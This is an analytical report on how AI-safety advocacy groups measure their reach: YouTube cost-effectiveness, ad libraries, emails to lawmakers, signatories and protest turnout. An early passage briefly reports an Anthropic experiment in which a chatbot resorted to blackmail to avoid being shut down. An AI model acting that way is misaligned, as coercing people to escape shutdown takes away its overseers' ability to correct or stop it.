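The creator may not agree with that message either. Green told the Post that he wanted to show his audience a range of views, and that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". This might make his channel more persuasive to sceptics, who would distrust a campaigner. The blog fromjason.xyz criticises Green for using ControlAI as a source, and argues that warnings of extinction are a strategy to get regulation that would kill open-source AI and leave the technology to a few billionaires.

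View counts also depend on a video's title. Spartz's 10-million-view video described an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a chatbot resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did badly at first. Its views rose by millions after Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from further down in Anthropic's paper. The film itself had not changed, so the increase reflects the appeal of the new title.

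YouTube asks creators to label videos that contain paid promotion, but the label does not include the fee. Without the fee, an outsider cannot calculate what a sponsored view cost. Industry money also funds influencer promotion. Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) discusses a WIRED report that Build American AI, an industry-funded group, used undisclosed influencer ads on TikTok and Instagram.

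### The YouTube cost-effectiveness study

The most serious attempt to compare the cost of AI safety videos is by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*. They took as their model GiveWell, which ranks charities by the good they do per dollar and publishes its spreadsheets. Abramovitch, who wrote most of the study, chose as its unit the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

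adjusted minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Abramovitch estimated how long people spent watching from the number of views, the length of each video and the share of it that the average viewer watched. A script collected views and lengths from YouTube, and Abramovitch assumed that the average viewer watched 33% of a video unless the creator supplied better data. Dividing the adjusted viewing time by cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar. Costs included unpaid work at the creator's market rate, because otherwise a channel could look efficient just by not paying its owner. Income from advertisements and sponsors reduced the cost.

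The three weights are matters of judgment:

- *Qa*, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a person chosen at random from the world's population. Abramovitch expected most values to lie between 1 and 10, but suggested a billion for an audience consisting only of the president of the United States.
- *Qf*, the fidelity of the message, is how much a minute of the video conveys compared with a minute by Robert Miles, a long-established AI safety YouTuber. If someone would exchange four minutes of a video for one of Miles's, its Qf is 1/4.
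- *Qm*, the alignment of the message, runs from −1 to 1 according to how closely it matches what the person doing the rating wants said. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give a video calling for a pause 0.5.

A PauseAI donor and a donor who opposes a pause should therefore get different rankings from the same data. Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own weights.

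#### From cost to adjusted minutes

Miles's channel makes a good worked example because its reference videos have a Qf of 1 by definition. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched it for 31.6 million minutes. Miles had been making videos for about ten years, and at $100,000 a year that came to $1 million. The channel therefore produced 31.6 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch rated its audience at 12, and the channel's total weight was also 12, so Qm must have been 1:

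31.6 × 12 × 1 × 1 ≈ 379 adjusted minutes per dollar

Miles then disputed the inputs. YouTube's own data gave the channel 46.4 million minutes, and Miles had received only about $300,000 in grants (a figure from an AI research tool, and lower than Miles had expected). Miles also appears on the channel Computerphile, where his later AI videos had an estimated 74.8 million minutes of viewing. Keeping the weight at 12 gives these results:

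| Minutes counted | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million, Abramovitch's estimate | $1 million | 31.6 | 379 |
| 46.4 million, the channel's own data | $1 million | 46.4 | 557 |
| 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 | 1,856 |
| 121.2 million, with later Computerphile videos | $300,000 | 404 | 4,849 |

The highest result is almost thirteen times the lowest, even before considering any disagreement about the weights. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's unpaid time, which is consistent with how the study treated everyone else. The last row also leaves out anything Computerphile spent on the videos. The second row is probably the fairest for Miles's own channel.

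#### Results by channel

Abramovitch found that good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. The best performers were AI Species (Spartz's channel, now called Species) and Cognitive Revolution, an interview podcast. Well-made videos of five to thirty minutes did better than long podcasts or very short clips.

The next table shows ten channels before any weighting. Michael Dickens, a commenter, calculated the views per dollar. Dickens also scored each channel by averaging its views and minutes per dollar, each relative to the ten-channel mean. The minutes per dollar were calculated from that score and the views per dollar. They are approximate, and scaled to match the study's own figures for Miles and for Trazzi's TikTok account.

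| Channel | Viewer minutes per dollar | Views per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 350 | 36 |
| AI Species | 340 | 35 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 240 | 23 |
| Future of Life Institute | 170 | 35 |
| The AI Risk Network | 140 | 8 |
| The Inside View (Trazzi's YouTube channel) | 60 | 7 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 32 | 7 |
| Rational Animations | 30 | 5 |
| Doom Debates | 20 | 1 |
| Michaël Trazzi (TikTok) | 18 | 217 |

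Trazzi's TikTok account ranks last by minutes and first by views, with six times as many views per dollar as the next channel. The choice of unit affects this ranking more than any difference in skill between the creators. Rational Animations ranks low on both measures because it spent about $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. AI in Context, made by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks where it does because of one video, which cost $126,000 including staff time. A member of its team agreed that the next video would probably do less well.

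Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy about ten minutes of viewing if spent on paying people the average world income to watch, and about eight if spent on promoting an existing YouTube video or on a Super Bowl advertisement. Most of the channels comfortably beat these benchmarks even without weights. Their advantage is larger than it looks, because the benchmarks leave out the cost of making a video. The benchmarks are not comparable with the 150 to 300 adjusted minutes, because that range includes a bonus for the audience (Qa), which Abramovitch set at 2 or more for every channel.

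#### Disputes over the data and the weights

Trazzi had the most complaints about the data. The study counted 17 million views for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, but that was the total for the institute's whole channel, and about 12 million of those views came from three films about autonomous weapons and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about a million views. At the estimated cost of $500,000, that is two views per dollar instead of about 35. Abramovitch confirmed that the figure covered the whole channel and accepted that the result was very uncertain. Trazzi also thought 33% was far too high an estimate of how much of a podcast people watch, since the average for his own most popular podcasts was 12%.

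Correcting the data on Trazzi's TikTok account didn't resolve the disagreement over it, because Trazzi and Abramovitch still differed tenfold over what a TikTok minute was worth. Trazzi said the study had missed about nine-tenths of the account's viewing time and that the cost was $8,000, not $24,000, which would have raised the result from 18 to 389 per dollar. Abramovitch insisted on counting the weeks Trazzi had worked before the grant began, which raised the cost to $26,000. That cost and Trazzi's later count of 4.15 million minutes give about 160 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch's total weight of 0.1 reduces this to 16, below the Super Bowl advertisement, while Trazzi's proposed weight of 1 leaves it at 160, among the good channels.

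Abramovitch defended the high rating for Miles's audience by describing an informal survey of about 50 people. Everyone named Miles first when asked about AI safety YouTubers, and three said they worked in the field because of the videos. Trazzi replied that Miles was simply the earliest. The survey also seems likely to favour channels popular with people already in AI safety, whereas a campaign group trying to reach ordinary voters would want to know about people outside the field.

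Several commenters doubted that value rises in proportion to viewing time. Jeff Kaufman would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long one, although the longer video would produce more minutes of viewing (240 million against 200 million). Kaufman added that the study's finding against short videos followed from its choice of unit. Abramovitch conceded that later minutes were worth a little less, but would still take five or six million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones. Abramovitch also asked when anyone had last acted because of a video under a minute long.

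Spartz cited advertising prices as evidence of a video's influence. A view of a short clip earns 10 to 100 times less than a view of a long video, which supports Abramovitch. But Spartz's own 40-minute video earned $7 per thousand views and a 10-minute one earned $4, so the video that was four times as long earned less than twice as much per view. This suggests that, at least among longer videos, extra minutes lose value faster than Abramovitch allowed for.

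There was also disagreement about views bought through advertising. Abramovitch saw no problem with them because the channel's costs include the advertising. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda said he would be "pretty shocked" if these viewers were as valuable as people who had chosen to watch. Chen agreed that they were worth less and that it was unclear how much less.

Liron Shapira, the host of Doom Debates, argued that the method was unfair to young channels, which invest early and grow later. Abramovitch had left out future growth because creators would all make optimistic cases for their own channels. Past averages are also an imperfect guide for a donor deciding what to fund next, because a channel's next $10,000 may buy much more or much less than its last $10,000.

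#### Minutes and what people do afterwards

For campaign groups, the most important objection to measuring viewing time is that watching is only a means to something else. One commenter compared viewer minutes to the number of bednets a charity distributes, when donors care about the cases of malaria it prevents. Abramovitch largely agreed, writing that what was really being bought was "engagement/thought or career change or protests or letters to the government". The Siliconversations video produced about one email for every 40 views, and Trazzi said the film with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, produced fewer emails. The Rational Animations film almost certainly had more viewing time.

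The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in the press, reported that 22% of people surveyed had lastingly changed their minds after exposure to its media work. The founder also estimated its cost-effectiveness at 254 unweighted minutes per dollar, but warned that the circulation figures behind this estimate were probably too high. If the survey result holds up, it is more informative than the number of minutes because it measures a change in the audience.

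A channel's makers may not know how valuable a minute of viewing is. 80,000 Hours, which makes AI in Context, has estimated that an hour spent watching the channel is between 1/3 and 1/300 as valuable as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. The top of that range is 100 times the bottom, whereas the highest minutes per dollar in the table above is less than 100 times the lowest.

The study also came from people with an interest in the subject. Chen wrote in the newsletter of Manifund, a platform for funding projects, that some of Manifund's most popular projects had been AI safety videos and that it might do more of them. Abramovitch distributes grants at Manifund. Mox, the venue where Chen was considering a fellowship for creators, later advertised one for twenty people, arguing that each dollar spent on AI safety videos yields about 120 viewer minutes. Mox left out the study's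 uncertainty, although Abramovitch had written that the study should not cause large shifts in funding. Publishing the inputs was still very useful, because Miles and Trazzi could not have corrected their figures without seeing them.

### What the advertising libraries disclose

Campaigns also buy ads directly from the platforms, and these leave a partial public record. Meta's Ad Library shows every ad currently running on Facebook and Instagram. Meta keeps ads it classes as about elections, politics or social issues for seven years. For each of these, the library gives the name of whoever paid, the approximate age, gender and location of the people who saw it, and ranges for spending and impressions. Ten ads that each fall in the $100 to $499 range could have cost between $1,000 and $4,990 in total. Meta publishes a more precise total for each political advertiser in a separate report.

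Google's Ads Transparency Center covers its search engine and YouTube similarly, but in the United States it gives spending only for election ads, which it defines as ads that feature candidates, officeholders, parties or ballot measures. Google would probably publish the spending on an ad urging viewers to tell a named senator to ban superintelligence, but not on one that only warned of human extinction. Meta's boundary is less clear, because AI was not among the social issues it listed in 2025, though an ad about AI might fall under security or the economy. The same campaign could therefore appear with its spending in one library and without it in the other, and could be missing from both after it ended.

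Neither Meta's nor Google's ad library shows how many people clicked, subscribed or wrote to a legislator because of an ad, or what groups paid creators. Meta's library can be searched for posts labelled as paid partnerships, but it doesn't show what the sponsor paid. Google's leaves out sponsored segments inside YouTube videos because they aren't Google ads. This is a serious omission for ControlAI, whose most-watched videos are sponsorships. Miotti's summary doesn't give an advertising budget or the cost of the creator partnerships. A group with a small total in the ad libraries could still have spent heavily on reach.

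The platforms' records of political ads in the EU largely stop in autumn 2025. New EU rules on political advertising took effect on 10 October that year, and Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads there rather than comply. Meta's ban includes ads on social issues. If a PauseAI chapter in the EU has no political ads on record after 10 October, it may have lost interest in advertising, had its ads refused, or run them as ordinary ads. A separate EU law requires large platforms to keep a public record of ordinary ads for a year after they last appear, including the number of people reached but not the amount spent. These rules don't apply in Britain, so the ad libraries remain more useful for ControlAI's British campaign than for its work in Germany.

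PauseAI lists among its achievements a Google Ads grant of $10,000 a month. Google's programme for nonprofits provides the grant as free advertising beside search results, up to that limit, so PauseAI cannot spend it on anything else. A nonprofit whose ads attract few clicks will use only part of the grant. At the programme's standard maximum of $2 a click, using all of it would bring at least 5,000 visits a month from people already searching for related topics.

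PauseAI's paid advertising appears to have been at an earlier stage. In its undated roadmap, the group proposes to experiment with social media ads using existing funds, spend more on them if it raises €200,000, and increase that spending drastically at €600,000. It would hire an agency for a large international media campaign only if it raised €1.2 million or more.

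## Messages to lawmakers: counts from the campaign tools and what followed

Writing to a legislator is often the first thing a supporter does that a politician might notice. Many supporters write through a campaign group's online tool, which lets the group count the messages. ControlAI has published the largest total, more than 195,000 messages. Their effect is much harder to measure. The only published estimate is that about 10,000 emails from British supporters won over between five and ten lawmakers.

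### How a contact tool works

The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* page has a typical American tool for writing to lawmakers. Visitors enter their details, and the tool finds their representative and two senators. It then drafts a message that visitors can edit. When they click "Send", the institute delivers the message to the legislators' inboxes. It also forwards any replies, so it could count both messages and replies.

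In Britain, ControlAI's *Write to your MP* tool uses a person's postcode to generate an email to their member of Parliament. In most other countries, people copy ControlAI's *Write to your representative* template into their own email program and send it themselves, so ControlAI cannot count those messages.

ControlAI does not state whether its totals count drafts generated, clicks on "Send", or messages accepted by the legislator's mail server. Counting drafts would give a larger number than counting accepted messages. Some tools open a finished draft in the visitor's own email program and have no record of whether the visitor sent it.

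The British charity mySociety runs a tool with more checks, WriteToThem. According to mySociety's *WriteToThem for campaigners*, it lets people write only to their own MP and checks that the MP's server has accepted the message. mySociety's *Do you know who represents you in Parliament?* adds that WriteToThem emails users two weeks later to ask whether they got a reply, and publishes a yearly table of how responsive each representative was. Campaigns can use WriteToThem for free, so a small group could have these checks without building them.

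A message may go unread even after a server has accepted it. M+R, an American agency that works for nonprofits and publishes yearly statistics on their email, counts a message as delivered even if it lands in a spam folder. An MP's staff also usually see the post first. García Martínez, ControlAI's lead briefer in Parliament, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the typical team is two to five people. They might record that 40 constituents had sent the same email without showing the MP a single copy.

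A campaign tool's log is least reliable on who sent each message. A postcode shows only that the sender knew a postcode in the constituency, and it would take an outside check to establish whether fake or duplicate messages inflate the totals. Most senders are probably honest, since they have little to gain from writing to an MP who doesn't represent them.

### ControlAI's totals

ControlAI's British tool displays a running count of its users. Miotti's summary of results gives the numbers of messages and senders up to January 2026, lgonza's assessment gives the number of British emails, and ControlAI's page on its American work gives the latest total.

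| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000+ people | undated, probably by September 2025 | people who had contacted their MP |
| 30,000+ people | December 2024 to January 2026 | people who contacted American or British lawmakers through the tools |
| 160,000+ messages | December 2024 to January 2026 | constituents' messages to American and British lawmakers |
| 10,000+ emails | up to May 2026 | emails from British subscribers |
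| 195,000+ messages | undated, probably by June 2026 | messages to elected officials |

Dividing 160,000 messages by 30,000 people gives about five messages each, though not necessarily sent on five separate occasions. An American has three members of Congress, and some tools, such as Democracy.io from the digital rights group EFF, can send a message to all of them at once. ControlAI's *How to Help* page points Americans to an "automated form to contact your Senators", so one visit would normally produce two messages, or three if the form also includes the representative.

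If British subscribers sent about 10,000 of the 160,000 messages, the other 150,000 went to American lawmakers. There were probably between 3,000 and 10,000 British senders, which leaves 20,000 to 27,000 Americans. Each American sent roughly six or seven messages on average, or about two visits to the tool at three messages a visit.

ControlAI recorded about one message for each of its 150,000 American subscribers and one for every five of its 50,000 British subscribers. Counting visits to the tool instead of messages removes most of this apparent difference, because it lowers the American rate to about one visit for every three subscribers.

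The 30,000 people who had written to a lawmaker by January 2026 equal 15% of the 200,000 addresses on ControlAI's mailing list in May. Some senders will never have subscribed or will have left the list since, so 15% is a rough upper limit on the share of subscribers who had written. It is not a firm limit for either date, because the list was presumably shorter in January, more subscribers may have written by May, and both numbers are rounded minimums. Still, it seems safe to say that most people on the list had never used the tool.

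The later total of 195,000 is about 35,000 higher. If supporters sent those messages in three months, they kept up the earlier average of about 11,400 a month; if they took five, the rate fell to about 7,000. The page has no date, so nobody outside ControlAI can tell how long the messages took.

The two totals may not count messages making the same request either. Miotti's covers messages about the extinction risk from superintelligence, while the one on the American page is for messages urging officials to support a prohibition. If the later total includes all the earlier messages, some of them may have asked for something milder. The subject line of the template for other countries mentions only "AI Safety and Regulation". An office that tallies mail by request could therefore count fewer people who want a ban.

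### PauseAI and Activoice

PauseAI's email figures are smaller and less exact. Da Rui and Fournes do not publish the results of the first campaign with Activoice, PauseAI's one-minute email tool, although these were the group's "first actual participation numbers". Each chapter gives Activoice its own list of politicians, so chapters in many countries can use it, but emails may go to a local representative in one country and a minister in another.

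The campaign before the AI summit in India in February 2026 produced "thousands of emails to representatives across fourteen countries", according to da Rui and Fournes. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, that is an average of about 140 to 700 per country. A minister who received all 140 emails would probably notice them, but members of a legislature of several hundred would hardly notice if the emails were spread evenly among them.

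Some of the emails seem to have gone to ministers or officials. PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026) asked supporters to email their country's "AI policymakers". The emails may have been well aimed, since ministers, not backbenchers, attend summits. But they shouldn't be added to ControlAI's count of messages from constituents, because the sender may not be the recipient's constituent, as when someone in Lyon writes to a minister elected in Paris.

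PauseAI France used Activoice in a later campaign about jobs. Da Rui and Fournes report "an estimated 1,000+ emails" to selected decision-makers. An estimate is odd here because Activoice is supposed to count the emails. Perhaps some supporters finished their emails outside the tool, or the chapter had only the number of drafts. For now, PauseAI can report how many emails people sent but not how many politicians answered. Its planned contact database is also meant to log responses.

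Members of PauseAI's British chapter emailed their MPs to ask them to sign the chapter's 2025 open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, and sixty parliamentarians signed, according to the forum post *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. The chapter has not reported how many emails were sent. A specific request is easier to evaluate than a general expression of concern, because each MP either signs or doesn't. With the number of emails sent to each MP, the chapter could have compared those who signed with those who did not.

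One of the 60 was the former defence secretary Des Browne, now Lord Browne of Ladyton. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page also lists him as a supporter, so the two groups' lists of lawmakers overlap.

### Are these response rates high?

M+R's 2026 *Benchmarks* study is the best available comparison, with 2025 medians for 180 nonprofits, mostly North American. It defines advocacy emails as those that ask the reader to sign a petition, email a decision-maker or take similar action online. Of the people who received one, 2.3% clicked a link and 1.4% completed the action.

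At that rate, one email to all of ControlAI's 200,000 subscribers would bring in 2,800 senders. Reaching 30,000 would take about eleven such emails, even if different people responded to each. The typical nonprofit in the study sent each subscriber two advocacy emails a year. ControlAI may email its list more often or get a better response, but many of the 30,000 probably also came from elsewhere, such as the Siliconversations video that led to about 2,000 emails.

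M+R also calculated that email produced 0.14 actions per subscriber over the year. To compare ControlAI with this, its messages first have to be turned into visits to the tool. Dividing the 150,000 American messages by three and adding the 10,000 British ones gives 60,000 visits in fourteen months:

60,000 × (12 ÷ 14) ÷ 200,000 ≈ 0.26 actions per subscriber per year

That is nearly twice the median. The comparison overstates ControlAI's rate by including people who came from videos rather than from an email. But it also understates the rate by dividing by the size of the list in May 2026, which must have been larger than the average over the period. The nonprofits in the study include old organisations such as the American Red Cross and the Sierra Club, whose lists probably contain many inactive addresses. ControlAI's subscribers seem to be at least as active as those of a typical nonprofit,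 but the evidence doesn't establish that they are more active.

M+R warns against comparing one year's edition with another, because different nonprofits take part each time. It also calculates each median separately, so the figures cannot be multiplied together. For example, two advocacy emails at 1.4% would give 0.03 actions per subscriber, a fifth of the 0.14 that M+R found. Newsletters can also ask readers to act, which may explain part of the difference.

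In Britain, Greenpeace's campaign collected 223,737 pledges from voters but produced only 10,315 emails to candidates, or one for every 22 pledges. ControlAI got about the same number of emails from 50,000 British subscribers, or one for every five. ControlAI should be expected to do better, because newsletter subscribers have asked to hear from a campaign in a way that people who make a pledge on the doorstep have not.

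### ControlAI against eight other campaigns

These figures don't show whether any lawmaker acted. The best source on that is lgonza's assessment, which compares ControlAI's campaign in Britain with eight others. It counts the lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement, which mentions the extinction risk, describes superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security, and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

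By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Unlike mailing list subscribers, the signatories are named publicly on ControlAI's website, so a reporter could count them or ask any of them whether they signed.

lgonza and the co-author chose the eight campaigns for their variety, and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful, which makes the comparison a demanding one. They recorded how many lawmakers each campaign had recruited, how long it took and how many staff worked on Parliament. They also rated how much each campaign asked of lawmakers and how new its issue was. The data on ControlAI came from its own report, its website and its staff.

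Six of the eight recruited members of Parliament. The yearly rates below are calculated from lgonza's totals, and the last column divides them by lgonza's lowest and highest estimates of parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time taken | What lawmakers did | Lawmakers per year | Per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | signed a statement on AI | 94 | 31 |
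| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | signed a parliamentary motion | 118 | 6–12 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 months | backed a referendum on the EU | 87 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour | 246 | 5.5 years | backed a climate and nature bill | 45 | 22–45 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | signed open letters | 17 | 8–33 |
| Results UK | 375+ | 40 years | joined parliamentary groups on development | 9 | 1–2 |
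| Conservative Environment Network | 130+ at its peak | 15 years | joined a caucus | 9 | 2–3 |

The other two were Greenpeace's drive for voters' pledges and a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge that 1,152 local councillors signed in about two months.

lgonza concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest campaigns and that its method, one-to-one briefings, won more lawmakers per staff member than Zero Hour's pressure from constituents. The first conclusion looks sound. The second depends on a staff estimate that could be out by a factor of two. If Zero Hour had two people working on Parliament, each won about 22 lawmakers a year, fewer than ControlAI's 31. If it had one, that person won 45. Zero Hour also relied heavily on volunteers, whose time this calculation leaves out.

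The yearly rate also depends on the starting date. lgonza counts from December 2024, when ControlAI reportedly began approaching parliamentarians. García Martínez, who held the meetings, writes that ControlAI started briefing them and asking for signatures in September 2024 and worked systematically from November. Counted from September, the campaign took 20 months and won 75 lawmakers a year, fewer than the People's Pledge. ControlAI may have mostly been testing its approach in those early months, but other campaigns also started slowly.

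Averages over a whole campaign also make older campaigns look worse. Most campaigns recruit the most sympathetic lawmakers first, and elections then remove some of them. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. Comparing each campaign's first sixteen months would be fairer, if anyone has the dates of the early signatures.

lgonza reports that ControlAI recruited about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, against 6.8% of councillors for the Palestine pledge. But 125 signatories are 8.9% of about 1,400, which is close to the combined membership of the Commons and the Lords, and 32 of them are in the other legislatures and should not be counted. Without them, the share is 6.6%, slightly below the councillors' figure.

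#### Unlike pledges

The lawmakers agreed to very different things, which is the most serious weakness of the comparison. An MP who signs an early day motion, as 412 did for the Big Ask, adds a name to a list that few voters see. Joining a caucus that supports broad environmental principles commits a lawmaker to little. lgonza acknowledges this and rates ControlAI's request as highly demanding, because signatories publicly support regulation on a technical and somewhat controversial subject.

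That rating is debatable. The statement asks the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation", which a member of the governing party can support fairly comfortably, and it does not ask for a ban. The word "extinction" makes it harder to support. Early on, staffers and MPs told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing that word, but they were wrong.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. This was a more demanding request than ControlAI's earlier statement. If all of them had already signed that statement, they made up about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories. The share is lower if some had not. ControlAI could calculate it by comparing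 the two lists of names, and it would measure commitment better than a further rise in the number of people who have signed the statement.

The government replied that a ban was not the right approach. lgonza's lobbying figures suggest one reason backbenchers' signatures might have limited effect. Between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza cautions that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and ControlAI was focusing on MPs and peers.

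lgonza and the co-author have ties to ControlAI, which matter most for the figures that required judgement, such as the ratings and staff estimates. They published their figures so that others could criticise them, which made the problem with Zero Hour's staff estimate visible. Their comparison measures only how quickly lawmakers signed, so it cannot support their conclusion that more money for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They acknowledge in the assessment's list of limitations that sign-ups are not the same as policy impact. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, sponsored by eleven MPs, that the Commons had not yet considered.

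### From briefing to signature

lgonza writes that the 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings". Dividing one by the other suggests that 78% of meetings led to a signature, but that would be a mistake, because some lawmakers signed without a meeting. ControlAI's actual conversion rate is about 48.5%. It covers only lawmakers who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began, and leaves out anyone who signed by email or just before the meeting started.

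Nearly one in two of the lawmakers who agreed to a meeting also agreed to ControlAI's request, a high rate for a request that staffers had called hopeless. ControlAI contacted lawmakers very widely, and those who accepted a meeting were presumably more curious or worried about AI than those who never replied. The rate could fall as ControlAI meets with more of the less interested majority. The number of invitations it sent would help show how far the rate could fall.

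Applying the rate to the meetings gives a rough account of where the signatures came from:

| Route | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Signed after a briefing (48.5% of 160) | up to about 78 |
| Signed because of constituents' emails alone | about 5–10 |
| Not explained by the published figures | about 37–42 |
| Total | 125 |

About a third of the signatories are therefore unaccounted for. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because some of the 160 meetings were not first briefings. García Martínez had held more than 150 meetings by February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory, including 14 with staff only.

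García Martínez's account suggests where the others came from. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. Growth was then steady until ControlAI had 40 to 50 supporters. After that, those supporters began introducing colleagues, and people ControlAI had never contacted came forward after seeing public statements. A peer who signs because a friend in the Lords recommended it would appear in neither of the first two rows. This explanation is plausible and would be good news for ControlAI, since such signatures require almost no resources from it, but García Martínez gives no count of them.

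The estimate for emails is the least certain number in the table. lgonza doesn't explain where the figure of five to ten comes from. An MP may not know what prompted a decision, and an MP who received 30 emails, accepted a briefing and then signed would count as a success for the briefing alone.

Winning a signature took 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with about two briefing meetings. The gap is smaller when measured by time, which is a fairer comparison. At a minute each, the emails would take supporters 17 to 33 hours in total. At 31 lawmakers per staff member per year, a signature won through briefings took about seven working days of staff time. The email figure leaves out the time spent building the tool and finding the supporters.

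The share of signatories attributed to emails alone also depends on which signatories are counted. ControlAI's British tool sends emails to MPs, and members of the House of Lords have no constituents. Only about 46 of the 125 signatories were MPs. The five to ten lawmakers attributed to emails alone make up 4% to 8% of all signatories, but if all of them were MPs, they make up between 11% and 22% of the signatories the emails could have influenced directly.

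There is no published result of this kind for the American messages, which make up more than nine-tenths of the January total. lgonza reports that ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months, with little more than one full-time employee. In September 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that bills in both countries now seek to ban superintelligence. But ControlAI has not published how many of the lawmakers who received messages went on to support such a bill. In Canada, where Miotti's totals count no messages, a single employee met about 100 lawmakers, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. Briefings can evidently have an effect without a large email campaign.

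### Do emails help to open doors?

Emails can help a campaign even when they don't persuade a lawmaker directly. An MP's office receives far more invitations than it can accept, and an email from a lobbyist about human extinction is easy to ignore. If a dozen constituents have recently written about the same issue, staff have a reason to accept. ControlAI's 10,000 British emails average about 15 per MP. García Martínez believes that the emails made the issue more salient, and that MPs found it easier to engage as they also saw colleagues taking part.

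Da Rui and Fournes argue more broadly that the letters are there to show that voters care. They think representatives notice that many people took the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. They expect some readers to object that a flood of clumsy letters won't persuade anyone, and reply that persuasion is the job of the people who give briefings.

This is in tension with how Activoice works, since it does both of those things for the sender. The easier a tool makes writing, the more messages people will send and the less each one reveals about its sender. A legislator who knows how such tools work may discount the messages. PauseAI's *Email builder*, an older guide to writing to politicians, gave almost the opposite reason for sending an email, that few people do it and so it will stand out. Both could be right at different stages. The first ten emails on a new subject may stand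 out because they are rare. After that, another email may make little difference until there are enough, perhaps a thousand, for the volume to be striking.

The timing in Britain is consistent with the emails having helped. Most of them date from the second half of 2025 onward, and García Martínez remembers meetings becoming easier to arrange once the campaign had 40 to 50 supporters. But sitting lawmakers who supported the campaign were also making introductions, and García Martínez mentions growing public alarm about deepfakes and the speed of AI development. Any of these could explain why meetings became easier to arrange.

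Peers are a rough comparison group for MPs, since they were exposed to nearly all of the same influences except constituents' emails. Of García Martínez's 140 first briefings, about 59 were with MPs or their staff and 49 with peers or theirs. That is about 9% of MPs and 6% or 7% of peers, so MPs were somewhat more likely to take a meeting, though ControlAI may have tried harder to meet them. By May about as many peers as MPs had signed, despite having fewer briefings, but peers can sign more freely because they never face an election. The comparison is consistent with emails helping to secure meetings, but it doesn't suggest that they made MPs more willing to sign.

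ControlAI could easily test whether emails from subscribers make MPs more likely to accept meetings. Before its next round of invitations, it could pick half of the constituencies at random and ask subscribers there to email their MP. If MPs in those constituencies accepted noticeably more meetings than the rest, the difference could be attributed to the emails. Researchers have already run experiments on whether contact from constituents changes how legislators vote, which is harder to influence than whether they accept a meeting. ControlAI has an average of 77 subscribers in each constituency, which should be enough to try this.

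## Protest turnout and sustained volunteering: headcounts and field studies

Going to a march takes an afternoon, while sending a prepared email takes a minute. Reporters, police and passers-by can also see who came to a march. The largest protests by AI safety groups have grown from a handful of people in 2023 to several hundred in 2026. None of the four groups appears to have published a retention figure showing how many marchers go on to do regular work for it.

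### Turnout from 2023 to 2026

Da Rui and Fournes mention the size of PauseAI's first protest, and Miller gives the size of the British chapter's early ones. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes the London march of February 2026, which its reporter followed. Four reports cover protests in the autumn of 2026: *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), from San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED; IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* (2026); and two short ones, Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) and Johansson's *Hundratals demonstrerade för en AI-paus* (2026), the latter for the Swedish newspaper Syre.

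| Date | Place | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | – | PauseAI's first | a handful |
| before June 2025 | UK | PauseAI UK's largest until then | fewer than 50 |
| 30 June 2025 | London | PauseAI, against Google DeepMind | about 60 |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull The Plug and others | about 300 at the peak |
| 20 October 2026 | San Francisco | Irreplaceable, outside OpenAI | about two dozen |
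| 19 November 2026 | San Francisco | outside Anthropic, during its stock market debut | more than 100 |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI | "hundreds" or about 1,000 |
| 5 December 2026 | Stockholm | PauseAI's Swedish chapter | up to 800 |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug | hundreds |

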